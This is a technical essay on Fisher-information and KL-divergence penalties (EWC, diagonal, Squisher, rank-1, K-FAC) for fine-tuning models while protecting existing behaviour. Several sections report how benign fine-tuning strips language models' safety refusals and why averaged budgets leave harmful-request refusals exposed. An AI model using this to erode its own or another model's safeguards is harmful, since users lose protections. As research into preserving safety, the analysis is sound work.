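Limiting ordinary weight movement isn't enough either. Awasthi and colleagues prove that training on a few examples must change other outputs by some minimum amount. This minimum depends on how strongly the weight directions needed for those examples also affect the other outputs. The result is weaker for larger training sets. In their experiments on linear and small non-linear models, this overlap predicted the side effects even when they penalised weight movement, while input similarity did not predict them. *The Geometry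 of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* also reports that weight changes of similar length can come with very different losses of general ability.

The quadratic formula can be an excellent estimate of damage. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues treat updates as safe when the formula stays under a chosen limit. They report an R² of 0.991 between predicted and actual damage across 30 tasks on LLaMA-3-8B. But that fit describes typical updates, and training with the penalty searches for updates to which the formula gives a low value, which will include some where the formula is wrong.

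### Change in outputs and change in loss

Because the quadratic formula measures change from the original model, it has no first-order term. The loss on a protected task usually does:

$$L(\theta_0+\delta) - L(\theta_0) = \nabla L \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \dots$$

Here $H$ is the curvature of the task's loss. The first term vanishes only if the slope $\nabla L$ is zero, meaning training on that task had converged. Much of continual learning theory assumes convergence. *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2020) expands each task's loss at the end of its training, and *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) defines forgetting as the rise in the first task's loss between two converged models.

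The difference can be large. Suppose the fact-checker gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9 on a group of claims of which only 80% are false. The slope of its loss there is 0.1. Raising $w$ by 0.1 increases the loss by 0.0104, while the KL divergence from the original model is only 0.0004 nats. A developer could keep well within a KL budget and still see a benchmark score get worse. (*CrispEdit* measures its constraint with a Bregman divergence, which likewise has no first-order term.)

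### From nats to behaviour

Call anything that an answer either does or doesn't do, such as refusing a request, a behaviour. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far its probability can move:

$$|\,\text{new probability} - \text{old probability}\,| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}\,.$$

The same inequality holds for averages over many prompts, so an average divergence of 0.02 nats allows the average probability of any behaviour to shift by at most 10 percentage points. Because the bound scales with the square root of the divergence, lowering it to 1 point requires an average divergence a hundred times smaller, 0.0002 nats.

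Pinsker's inequality is close to exact for behaviours that occur about half the time. For example, a rise from 50% to 60% corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.0204 nats. At the same divergence, an uncommon behaviour can't change by as many percentage points, though its relative change may be greater. With 0.02 nats, a behaviour that appeared in 1% of answers can rise to about 4.4%.

These figures apply to the actual KL divergence. If a developer puts $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ into the inequality instead, the result is an estimate because it omits the remainder.

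### Rare prompts and long answers

An average budget also leaves rare prompts exposed. Suppose one protected prompt in a thousand is a harmful request, and the average divergence is 0.02 nats. If nothing else changes, the divergence on each harmful request can reach 20 nats, enough to reduce the probability of refusal from 100% to about two in a billion. Reducing it to 5% takes only 3 nats per harmful request, which adds 0.003 to the average. Even under the strict budget of 0.0002, refusal of these requests could fall to 82%.

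Sampling makes this worse. If a developer computes the Fisher matrix from 100 random prompts, there is a 90% chance that none will come from this thousandth. The matrix then contains no direct information about refusals, and it protects them only to the extent that they share weights with other behaviour.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that training without a Fisher constraint can damage safety far more than general knowledge. They fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-7B that gave no unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests, using 100 harmless instructions. It then answered 72.4% of the requests unsafely, although its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 74.0% to 70.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe answers rose from zero to 85.7% and the knowledge score fell by 14 points. A developer who protected and tested only general knowledge in Qwen would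 have seen only a mild side effect. The remedy is partly to choose the protected data differently, for example by giving harmful requests their own budget.

Long answers raise a similar problem. A language model picks tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, where the expectation is over answers the original model would write. Fisher information adds up the same way, because the cross terms between different tokens average to zero.

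At an average of 0.001 nats per token, a 500-token answer accumulates 0.5 nats of divergence. Pinsker's inequality then allows the probability of some property of the whole answer to shift by up to 50 percentage points. Keeping the total to 0.02 nats would require an average of 0.00004 per token. If the first five tokens settle the behaviour, only their divergence matters, and at 0.001 nats each the limit is 5 points. But an average of 0.001 over the whole answer doesn't guarantee that limit, because all 0.5 nats could fall on the first token.

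Refusals depend heavily on their opening words. When Guo and colleagues made the damaged Llama model begin its answers with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", unsafe answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% without further training. In a version with more safety training, they fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. A penalty that averages over tokens gives those few opening words little weight.

### When training curves towards sensitive weights

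A theory published in February 2026 concerns which weight changes training will produce, whereas the discussion so far has covered what a given change does. The theory tries to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data often damages safety within a few steps. If safety depends on only a few directions among billions, a random update should almost always miss them.

The researchers call their answer the Alignment Instability Condition, and it has three parts. The Fisher matrix for the safe behaviour must have nearly all its weight in a few directions. The first fine-tuning step must almost avoid those directions. And as the weights move, the fine-tuning gradient must turn towards them. The researchers call this turning curvature coupling. After training for a time $t$, the weights have moved by roughly

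$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g ,$$

where $\nabla g$ describes how the fine-tuning gradient $g$ changes from place to place. The first term contains almost no movement in sensitive directions, by the second condition. The second term does, by the third condition, so the drift into sensitive directions grows as $t^2$. Damage grows as the square of the drift, and hence as $t^4$. Twice the training time gives four times the drift and sixteen times the damage.

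A two-weight example shows the mechanism. Let $w_1$ have a Fisher value of 100 and $w_2$ a Fisher value of zero, and let the correction loss be $w_2 + w_1w_2$, starting from (0, 0). The first gradient is (0, 1), so training at first moves only $w_2$, the harmless weight. But as $w_2$ becomes negative, so does the gradient for $w_1$, which moves $w_1$ to about $t^2/2$ after training time $t$. The damage is 0.00125 nats at $t = 0.1$ and 0.02 nats at $t = 0.2$.

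The published proof has a gap, again in the remainder. The weights have moved a distance proportional to $t$, so the quadratic formula may be wrong by a multiple of $t^3$. For short training times $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$, so the error could be larger than the damage the theorem is supposed to guarantee. If the first direction of movement has exactly no effect on the protected outputs, the $t^3$ part disappears, but a remainder of order $t^4$ is left, which can add to the predicted damage or cancel it. Fourth-power growth is therefore plausible, but the proof does not establish that the damage grows at least that fast.

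The researchers did not measure it either. Their experiments did not track damage over training time, and they say that calculating the curvature term for real models is computationally prohibitive. They did test the first condition and a measure of overlap.

For the first condition, they computed Fisher matrices from 100 safe answers, after compressing each weight matrix's gradients to 4,096 numbers by random projection. A few directions held most of the weight. Some of this concentration is unavoidable, because a matrix made from 100 gradients can have at most 100 directions with non-zero weight. Guo and colleagues provide a fairer test because they have a control, also with 100 inputs. The strongest direction held 49% of the Fisher weight in the top 64 directions for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. The gap is real but not enormous, and it may be partly because refusals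 resemble one another more than answers about science do.

A behaviour that occupies few directions may still share them with other behaviours. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* reports that the subspaces involved in safety are not linearly distinct from those involved in general-purpose learning.

The overlap score is the quadratic formula without the factor of 1/2, applied to the compressed weight changes after fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, and an AI judge rated the models' answers to 520 harmful queries on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

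| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Harmless instructions selected to break safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
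| Compliance with harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all the weights were trainable, the overlap scores for bad medical and risky financial advice resembled those for openly harmful data, and the three benign datasets scored much lower. But the overlap for the selected instructions did not stand out from the benign sets. School mathematics also complicates the comparison, because the researchers count it as benign, yet it made Qwen nearly as harmful as bad medical advice did. Calculating the score requires the final weight changes, so a developer can do it only after fine-tuning.

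The score failed for LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The researchers found no clear relation between overlap and harmfulness when they used it. They suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which makes the original Fisher matrix a poor guide, or that its restricted updates strengthen the curvature effect. Either explanation would matter for corrections, since developers often make them with LoRA.

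Other evidence supports the broader claim that a harmless-looking first step is little guarantee of safety. Guo and colleagues chose the 100 instructions whose gradients conflicted least with safety, by one measure. A Llama model trained on them still gave unsafe answers 54.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% after training on random instructions. Explanations for this conflict. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) attributes the loss of safety to early training, which sets a persistent direction, and later fine-tuning pulls the model back along it.

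### Does the theory apply to constrained training?

The fourth-power argument applies to unconstrained gradient descent. A penalty acts at every step, so it also opposes movement that begins later. In the two-weight example, a penalty with $\lambda = 7.1$ pulls $w_1$ back with a force of 710 times its displacement. By $t = 0.2$, $w_1$ has reached about 0.0003, compared with 0.02 without the penalty, and the damage is about 0.000004 nats, roughly five thousand times less. Projection would keep $w_1$ at exactly zero.

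The objection to existing defences is therefore too broad if it means that curvature defeats every constraint that looks safe at the start. It does hold in a narrower form: the sensitive directions change as the weights move, and a Fisher matrix computed at $\theta_0$ does not reflect those changes.

Guo and colleagues measured how much such a matrix can change. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest Fisher value in any direction for refusals rose 11.2-fold in one weight matrix of the last layer but fell in the middle layers. For the science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold in that weight matrix.

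The 11.2 probably overstates how far the true Fisher matrix changed, because Guo and colleagues used recorded refusals instead of the model's own answers. When a model stops refusing, the recorded refusal becomes an unlikely answer, and its gradient grows for that reason alone. For example, if the fact-checker's probability for "refuted" falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the squared slope of that label rises 25-fold, from 0.01 to 0.25, while the true Fisher value rises less than threefold, from 0.09 to 0.25.

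Even so, a moderate change in curvature weakens the budget. If the curvature of the KL divergence along the straight line from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$ never exceeds $k$ times its value at $\theta_0$, the damage is at most $k$ times the formula's value. With $k = 3$, a calculated 0.02 nats could be as much as 0.06, and Pinsker's limit rises from 10 percentage points to 17. With $k = 11.2$, the limit would be 33 points.

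### Recomputing the Fisher matrix

The obvious response is to recompute $F$ during the correction. Online EWC, a variant for long series of tasks, updates $F$ only once per task, so the matrix stays fixed within a single correction. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2024) gives the update rule, which multiplies the old Fisher values by a decay factor and adds those of the latest task.

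The Fisher diagonal can be updated more often with a moderate increase in compute, but not at every step. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) states that computing the diagonal takes one forward and one backward pass through the network per example and requires storing two numbers per weight. With 1,000 protected prompts and correction batches of 32, a refresh every 100 steps would add about 31% to the number of passes. A refresh at every step would multiply the number of passes by more than thirty.

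There is little evidence for the benefit. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) compares a method that stores a full Fisher matrix after the first task with one that stores only the diagonal and lets the rest of the curvature emerge from feedback inside the network as it trains. The first task's loss rose by a similar amount under both, but the second method kept more accuracy on that task. The researchers suspect the full matrix did worse because it had gone out of date.

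Recomputing the Fisher matrix doesn't make the formula exact, either. When the fact-checker has gone from 0.9 to 0.8, its Fisher value is 0.16, and the formula with that value gives 0.053 nats. The true divergence is 0.037 and the old matrix gave 0.030, so the new estimate is further off in this case, though it overestimates the damage rather than underestimating it. For a move towards greater confidence, it would underestimate the damage. Refreshing the matrix late carries a worse risk, because once a model has stopped refusing, a Fisher matrix built from its current answers measures which parameters support compliance. The refresh is most useful while the protected behaviour is still intact, and a developer can check that only by running the model on the protected prompts. Comparing its outputs with the original model's gives the real divergence on those prompts, with no approximation error.

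Correcting a heuristic is also a different problem from the one in the February theory, which describes how harmless training destroys safe behaviour. In a correction, the theory's second condition will often fail because the gradients tend to overlap with protected behaviour from the first step. In that case, the theory predicts that drift grows in proportion to $t$ and damage as $t^2$, so doubling the training time only quadruples the damage, but the damage starts at once. The first condition is also less certain when the protected behaviour is as broad as general knowledge. It fits best when a developer trains a model to stop refusing harmless requests but wants it to keep refusing harmful ones. The protected refusals then depend on a few sensitive directions, and the correction pushes directly against them.

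## How accurate is the diagonal approximation?

EWC uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix because the rest is too large to store. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 478,410 weights, tiny by current standards, on handwritten digits. Its full Fisher matrix would have 229 billion entries and take up about 0.9 terabytes at four bytes per entry, while the diagonal takes up 2 megabytes.

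A developer can calculate the penalty for one step without storing the matrix, because $\delta^\top F\,\delta$ is the average of $(s_{xy}\cdot\delta)^2$ over the model's answers. But this requires either storing a gradient for every example, each as large as the model, or running the protected data through the network at every training step. A developer willing to do the second might as well measure the actual KL divergence.

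### What the diagonal leaves out

Suppose two weights feed the same unit of a network and their inputs are nearly always active together. Raising either weight then has much the same effect on the outputs, and the Fisher matrix might be

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3.6 \\ 3.6 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{cost} = \tfrac12\left(4\delta_1^2 + 4\delta_2^2 + 7.2\,\delta_1\delta_2\right).$$

The diagonal approximation drops the last term. For the step (1, −1), the two changes almost cancel and the true cost is 0.4, but the diagonal gives 4. For (1, 1) they reinforce each other and the true cost is 7.6, but the diagonal again gives 4. ("True" here means according to the full quadratic formula.)

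The diagonal approximation can reject harmless steps and accept harmful ones. With a damage budget of 0.05 nats, it rejects (0.2, −0.2), which would cause only 0.016 nats of damage, and accepts (0.1, 0.1), which would cause 0.076. Lowering the budget enough to exclude the harmful step would put the harmless one even further over the limit.

The diagonal approximation also ignores how changing one weight can offset the side effects of changing another. Suppose the correction requires lowering the first weight and doesn't depend on the second, so $g = (1, 0)$. The best step under the diagonal approximation changes only the first weight. The best step under the full matrix also raises the second weight by nine-tenths as much, which cancels most of the effect on the protected outputs. For 0.01 nats of damage, the correction loss falls by 0.16 with the full matrix and by 0.07 with the diagonal.

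Even weak interactions add up in larger groups of weights. If 1,000 weights have equal diagonal entries and every off-diagonal entry is a tenth of that size, the full Fisher penalty for moving all the weights by the same amount is about a hundred times what the diagonal predicts. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* derives an upper limit on forgetting under diagonal EWC, which grows in proportion to the number of weights. This limit covers the worst case, and typical steps may cause far less forgetting.

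If the changes to different weights are random and independent, the interactions cancel on average and the diagonal correctly estimates the expected side effects. Missing interactions are therefore unlikely to explain the result of Kirkpatrick and colleagues' noise test. But training does not move weights at random. When correction prompts resemble protected ones, their gradients tend to push the same groups of weights together, and the diagonal is most likely to underestimate the side effects of these steps.

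Researchers can compare the diagonal with the full matrix only in very small networks. In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did so for a small diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Using gradients from 1,024 samples at each noise level, they measured a relative error for the diagonal close to 1.0 at every level, and 1.0 is the error a matrix of zeros would have.

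This measure penalizes any diagonal approximation heavily, because a large matrix has many more entries off the diagonal than on it. In the 1,000-weight example, the error would already be 0.95. With an error near 1, the diagonal can still give good predictions for random weight changes, but it misses nearly all the information about coordinated ones. Kronecker-factored approximations (K-FAC) are designed to recover some of that information within each layer.

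### Five ways to compute the diagonal

Estimating the diagonal entries introduces a separate error. The original EWC paper did not explain how to compute them and came with no official code, so later researchers wrote their own versions. Van de Ven compared five of them. We can see how they differ in the example of the fact-checker that gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9.

The exact version follows the definition of the Fisher matrix. For every protected example, it averages the squared slopes of all possible answers, weighted by the model's own probabilities. This gives the fact-checker's 0.09, but it requires a separate gradient for each possible answer. A version that needs less computation does the same calculation on a random subset of the data, 500 examples in van de Ven's tests.

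Sampling draws one answer per example from the model's own probabilities and squares only that answer's slope. For the fact-checker, the result is 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 otherwise, which averages to the correct 0.09. The empirical Fisher instead uses the answer recorded in the dataset. If the recorded label on all such claims is "refuted", it gives 0.01, a ninth of the correct value.

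The batched version also uses recorded answers, but it combines the slopes of a whole batch of examples before squaring. It is probably popular because PyTorch, a programming library, normally provides only the combined gradient. Two widely used continual learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, compute the diagonal this way, and van de Ven thinks it is probably the most common version in published work. However, opposite slopes cancel when they are combined. If a batch has nine claims labelled "refuted" and one labelled "supported", and the fact-checker's slopes are 0.1 for each of the nine and −0.9 for the other, they add up to zero. The weight then looks free to move, whereas squaring the slopes before averaging them would have given 0.09.

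Van de Ven tested all five on Split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs divided into five tasks, running each 30 times with its best $\lambda$. Accuracy is the final model's average over all the tasks.

| Version | Final accuracy | Standard error | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 84.91% | 0.65 | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.57% | 0.72 | 668 s |
| Sampled answers | 83.77% | 0.72 | 817 s |
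| Empirical | 83.28% | 0.77 | 817 s |
| Batched | 83.38% | 0.66 | 667 s |
| No EWC | 69.53% | 1.34 | 627 s |

Van de Ven concludes that exact computation is substantially better, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The gap between the exact and empirical versions is 1.6 percentage points, only about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs were independent. Every version scored at least about 14 points higher than training without EWC. On Split MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, all five versions reached about 99%.

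The choice of $\lambda$ matters more. On Split MNIST, the batched version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. Averaging probably explains much of this difference. Li and colleagues point out that most training code averages the loss over a batch. If the slopes of 128 examples are independent and centred on zero, the square of their average is typically 128 times smaller than the average of their squares. A published $\lambda$ is therefore of little use without the code that produced the Fisher values. Using a value tuned for the batched version with an exact diagonal could make the penalty more than a hundred times too strong.

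Van de Ven advises anyone short of computing power to use fewer examples rather than a cruder formula. But even with fewer examples, the exact formula can't be computed for a chatbot, because there are too many possible answers. The developer has to sample instead, by having the original model write an answer to each protected prompt and squaring the gradient of that answer's log-probability.

The sampled estimate is right on average, but it can be far off in a single run if the model is very confident. Suppose the fact-checker gives "refuted" a probability of 0.999 on every claim. The true Fisher value is 0.001, and nearly all of it comes from the one answer in a thousand that is "supported". A sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no "supported" answers, in which case the estimate is 0.000001.

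### The case against the empirical Fisher

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the empirical Fisher, despite its name, is not an estimate of the Fisher matrix from data, because it uses the recorded labels, which do not come from the model's own distribution.

In linear regression, the true Fisher matrix depends only on how the predictions change with the weights. The empirical Fisher also multiplies each example's contribution by the model's squared error on it, so an example with an error of 0.1 counts a hundredth as much as one with an error of 1. If the model fits all the data perfectly, the empirical Fisher is zero, even though the loss is still curved. EWC with the empirical Fisher therefore gives the most weight to the examples the model handled worst, when it should give the most to those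 it handled best.

The usual defence of the empirical Fisher is that a well-trained model's probabilities approach the true frequencies of the labels, so recorded labels behave like samples from the model. Kunstner and colleagues reply that this requires a model that can represent the true distribution and enough data relative to the model's size. Large networks often fail the second condition because they can fit their training labels almost perfectly. High accuracy doesn't show that a model meets the first condition. In the paper's logistic regression examples, the model that met it was right 73% of the time, while the models that didn't were right at least 85% of the time and had misleading empirical Fishers.

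In their experiments, however, they multiplied gradients by the inverse of the matrix to speed up ordinary training, rather than using the matrix in a penalty. On one regression problem, the resulting steps pointed almost opposite to the correct ones. Van de Ven's results suggest that the empirical Fisher does less harm in a penalty, and Garg and colleagues still regard it as practical for continual learning. Even so, there is little reason to choose it, because Kunstner and colleagues note that sampling one label per example gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher with the same amount of gradient computation. For a chatbot, sampling labels means generating answers first, but this only has to be done once.

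### Why confident answers lose their protection

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) traces much of EWC's poor performance to confident predictions. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of answer $k$ is $p_k - y_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives that answer and $y_k$ is 1 for the recorded answer and 0 for the others. If the model gives the recorded answer a probability near 1, all these slopes are near zero. The gradients for earlier layers are computed from these slopes, so they shrink too. EWC estimates a weight's importance from its gradients, so it treats the weights behind the model's most reliable answers as unimportant.

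Liu and Chang's remedy, logits reversal, flips the sign of every score before converting the scores into probabilities, but only when computing importance. The right answer then gets the lowest probability, so its gradient is large. With two possible answers, the importance of a weight like the fact-checker's is $(1-p)^2$ under the empirical Fisher, $p(1-p)$ under the true Fisher and $p^2$ after reversal, where $p$ is the probability of the recorded answer.

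| Probability of the recorded answer | Empirical Fisher | True Fisher | Logits reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

Computing the Fisher value exactly only reduces the problem, because the true value also falls towards zero as the model becomes more confident. That is correct for small changes, since a slight change in the scores hardly affects a probability of 0.999, but it underestimates the effect of large ones. If a correction takes the fact-checker from 0.999 to 0.5, the true divergence is 0.69 nats, but the quadratic formula gives 0.024 with the true Fisher value and 0.00002 with the empirical one. This matters because models are often very confident about the behaviour a developer most wants to keep, such as refusing a plainly dangerous request.

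Liu and Chang tested reversal on image classifiers that learned new classes in stages, with one shared output layer and no stored images from earlier stages. When a network learned 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 first and the rest in ten stages, its final accuracy was 11.5% with ordinary EWC and 44.9% with reversal. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the same schedule led to 5.8% accuracy with ordinary EWC and 58.9% with reversal. The gain was smaller when the CIFAR-100 classes were spread evenly over ten stages, from 10.6% to 29.4%.

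They also trained a vision-language model on four tasks in sequence. On one task, judging whether a statement fits a pair of photographs, accuracy was about 73% when the model first learned it. After the remaining tasks, it had fallen to 52.1% with ordinary EWC and 66.5% with reversal, and the two versions learned the last task equally well. Even with reversal, accuracy on the first task, answering questions about pictures, fell from 68% to 34%.

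These gains are large, but it is unclear how much of them comes from ranking the weights better. The supplement to *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* reports that, for images of one class, the total importance of the last-layer weights for the correct answer is 0.219 under EWC and 41.38 after reversal. That is about 190 times higher, so the reversed penalty would be far stronger at the same $\lambda$. The experiments also build on PyCIL, one of the libraries that van de Ven found to use the batched shortcut. A comparison with EWC using an exact diagonal, with $\lambda$ tuned separately for each method, would give a clearer measure of how much the ranking helps.

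Reversal also loses the link to KL divergence, so half the importance score times a squared weight change no longer estimates damage in nats. Because the reversed probabilities must still add up to 1, they shift to answers the model considered very unlikely, and some of the protection goes to weights that hardly matter. In the supplement's figures, one wrong class still gets a value of 11.12. The supplement describes the method as a competitive baseline that is not meant to be state of the art. On the ten-stage CIFAR-100 test, reversal averaged 62.1%, compared with 26.4% for EWC and 65.2% for the best of three specialised methods the supplement lists.

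An older alternative, Memory Aware Synapses, avoids the vanishing slopes by measuring how strongly each weight affects the raw scores. It reached 29.1% on the ten-stage CIFAR-100 test. Liu and Chang object that it protects the weights behind large negative scores, even though those scores barely affect the probabilities. Benzing (2022), in *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, found that the method approximates the square root of the Fisher information. Taking the root narrows the gap between confident and uncertain answers. The Fisher values at probabilities of 0.5 and 0.999 differ 250-fold, but their roots differ only 16-fold. This may partly explain why Memory Aware Synapses did better than EWC. It can't fully explain the result, because Benzing found that Synaptic Intelligence, which tracks how much each weight helped to reduce the loss during training,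 also approximates the square root, and it did no better than EWC on the same test.

### Cheaper substitutes

Computing even the Fisher diagonal takes time and suitable data. Li and colleagues propose replacing it with the running average of each weight's squared gradient, which the Adam optimiser already keeps to adjust its step sizes. They call this substitute the Squisher.

Adam's running average of squared gradients has several of the faults already described. Adam uses recorded labels and squares the gradient of a whole batch. The average also includes gradients computed at earlier weights. At the usual setting, a gradient from a thousand steps ago still counts about a third as much as the latest one.

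Li and colleagues tested the substitute in six settings, including combining several fine-tuned models into one, deleting unimportant weights and EWC. It came close to the empirical Fisher in most of them. The results below are for EWC when the network knew which task it faced.

| Test | Empirical Fisher | Squisher | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 99.59% | 98.59% | 95.93% |
| Shuffled digits | 94.55% | 94.47% | 78.17% |
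| Split CIFAR-100 | 75.96% | 75.30% | 61.82% |

The paper describes the Squisher as slightly better here, but in its own figures the Fisher is slightly ahead on all three. The Squisher does save time. In the EWC experiments, computing the Fisher values took about 20 minutes, while loading Adam's values took under a second.

The Squisher was a less reliable substitute for the Fisher when the network had to work out the task for itself. On shuffled digits, where the network had to identify both the digit and the task, accuracy was 48.3% with the Fisher, 46.7% with no penalty and 29.6% with the Squisher. Li and colleagues also had to multiply Adam's values by roughly the number of examples used to compute the Fisher. Without that adjustment, accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 was 61.5%, no better than with no penalty.

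For correcting a chatbot, the larger difficulty is that Adam's averages describe the data the model last trained on, so the developer can't use them to protect its performance on a different dataset. If the heuristic came from that last stage of training, the averages may assign high importance to the weights that produce it. Developers also rarely publish these averages, so few people outside the company that trained the model can use them.

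Wang and colleagues' method for diffusion models costs no more to store than a diagonal but keeps some of the interactions. When an image is mostly noise, they argue, a trained diffusion model does almost the same thing to every input, so the gradients for different examples are nearly parallel. The Fisher matrix is then close to rank-1, which means that a single direction accounts for almost all of it. They estimate this direction by the average gradient $\mu$ and use the penalty

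$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,c\,(\mu\cdot\delta)^2,$$

where $c$ sets the scale. In the correlated two-weight example, a rank-1 matrix along (1, 1) gives the step (1, 1) its true cost of 7.6. The step (1, −1) costs nothing, compared with a true cost of 0.4 and the diagonal's 4. The drawback is that every direction at right angles to $\mu$ is free, and in a large network that is all but one of them.

The researchers trained image generators on a few classes at a time, using four datasets. They scored the images by FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better). On its own, the rank-1 penalty was not consistently better than the diagonal one. The benefit appeared when they combined it with replay, in which the new model also learns to match the old model on images the old model generated.

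| Average FID after the last task | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal penalty only | 62.2 | 99.9 | 128.6 | 86.1 |
| Rank-1 penalty only | 65.2 | 96.9 | 120.0 | 74.3 |
| Replay only | 10.1 | 19.1 | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| Replay and diagonal penalty | 14.3 | 27.7 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Replay and rank-1 penalty | 7.6 | 15.4 | 50.5 | 48.5 |

Adding the diagonal penalty to replay made the images worse on all four datasets, which fits the finding that the diagonal misses most of this model's curvature. But Wang and colleagues used a penalty strength of $\lambda = 15{,}000$ throughout, and the diagonal might have done better with a $\lambda$ tuned for it, since the best value can vary so much between Fisher estimates.

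The argument for a single direction assumes that inputs are mostly noise, but ordinary text prompts are not. Even for refusals, the strongest direction Guo and colleagues found accounted for just under half of the measured Fisher weight, so a rank-1 penalty built on it would leave the rest unprotected.

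## Do Kronecker-factored approximations do better?

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps the interactions between weights in the same layer and needs only a few times the storage of a diagonal approximation. Martens and Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up ordinary training. When used as a penalty against forgetting, it usually works better than the diagonal approximation, but the margin ranges from negligible to large across tests.

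### The derivation for one layer

A layer multiplies its vector of input activations $a$ by its weight matrix $W$ to give the outputs $h = Wa$. Let the output gradient $g$ list how fast an answer's log-probability rises with each entry of $h$. Raising $W_{ij}$, the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, by $\delta$ raises $h_i$ by $\delta a_j$. The slope of the log-probability with respect to $W_{ij}$ is therefore $g_i a_j$, and the slopes for the whole layer form the outer product $g a^\top$.

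Each entry of the Fisher matrix is the average product of two slopes. For the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ and the weight from input $l$ to output $k$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l\, g_i g_k] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[a_j a_l]\;\mathbb{E}[g_i g_k].$$

The left side is exact. The right side treats the input activations as statistically independent of the output gradients, so the average of the product becomes the product of the averages. With $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $S = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$, the layer's block of the Fisher matrix is

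$$F_{\text{layer}} = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes gg^\top\big] \;\approx\; A \otimes S .$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ replaces each entry of $A$ with that entry times the whole matrix $S$. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) gives this derivation for the layers of large language models. As with the diagonal, the gradients in $S$ should come from answers sampled from the model itself.

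In the earlier example of two correlated weights, $A$ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, and the unit's average squared gradient is 4. $A \otimes S$ then has 4 on the diagonal and 3.6 off it, the same as the full matrix. K-FAC therefore gives the correct penalties, 0.4 for the step (1, −1) and 7.6 for (1, 1), whereas the diagonal approximation gave 4 for both.

### What K-FAC leaves out

The independence assumption can fail badly. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) expresses the error as the gap between the average of the Kronecker products and the Kronecker product of the averages. Suppose that on one protected prompt in a hundred, an input feature is 1 and the squared output gradient is 0.2, and that both are 0 on the rest. The true Fisher value of the weight connecting that input to that output is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. K-FAC multiplies the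 separate averages, 0.01 and 0.002, and gets 0.00002, a hundredth of the true value.

The diagonal avoids this error because it averages the squared slope directly. The example is extreme, since real output gradients are rarely zero on all the other prompts. But some safety behaviour may be similar, with features that respond only to dangerous requests and outputs that matter only when those features are active.

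K-FAC needs a further assumption for language models. A language model applies the same layer at every token, and its prediction of the next token may depend on the layer's outputs at many earlier positions. The exact Fisher matrix therefore includes products of gradients from different positions, which K-FAC usually drops.

K-FAC also omits every interaction between layers. Suppose one layer multiplies a signal by $u$ and the next multiplies it by $v$, with both weights at 1. If $u$ rises by 0.1 and $v$ falls by 0.1, the product is 0.99, so the output hardly changes. The full Fisher matrix gives this step a penalty of zero, but K-FAC penalizes each change separately and adds the results. If both weights rise by 0.1, the changes reinforce each other, and K-FAC gives half the penalty that the full matrix gives.

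Even with exact blocks for each layer, ignoring interactions between layers can underestimate the full quadratic penalty, but by no more than a factor of the number of layers that change. Changing five layers can therefore cause at most a fivefold underestimate in this way. For a diagonal approximation, the corresponding factor is the number of weights.

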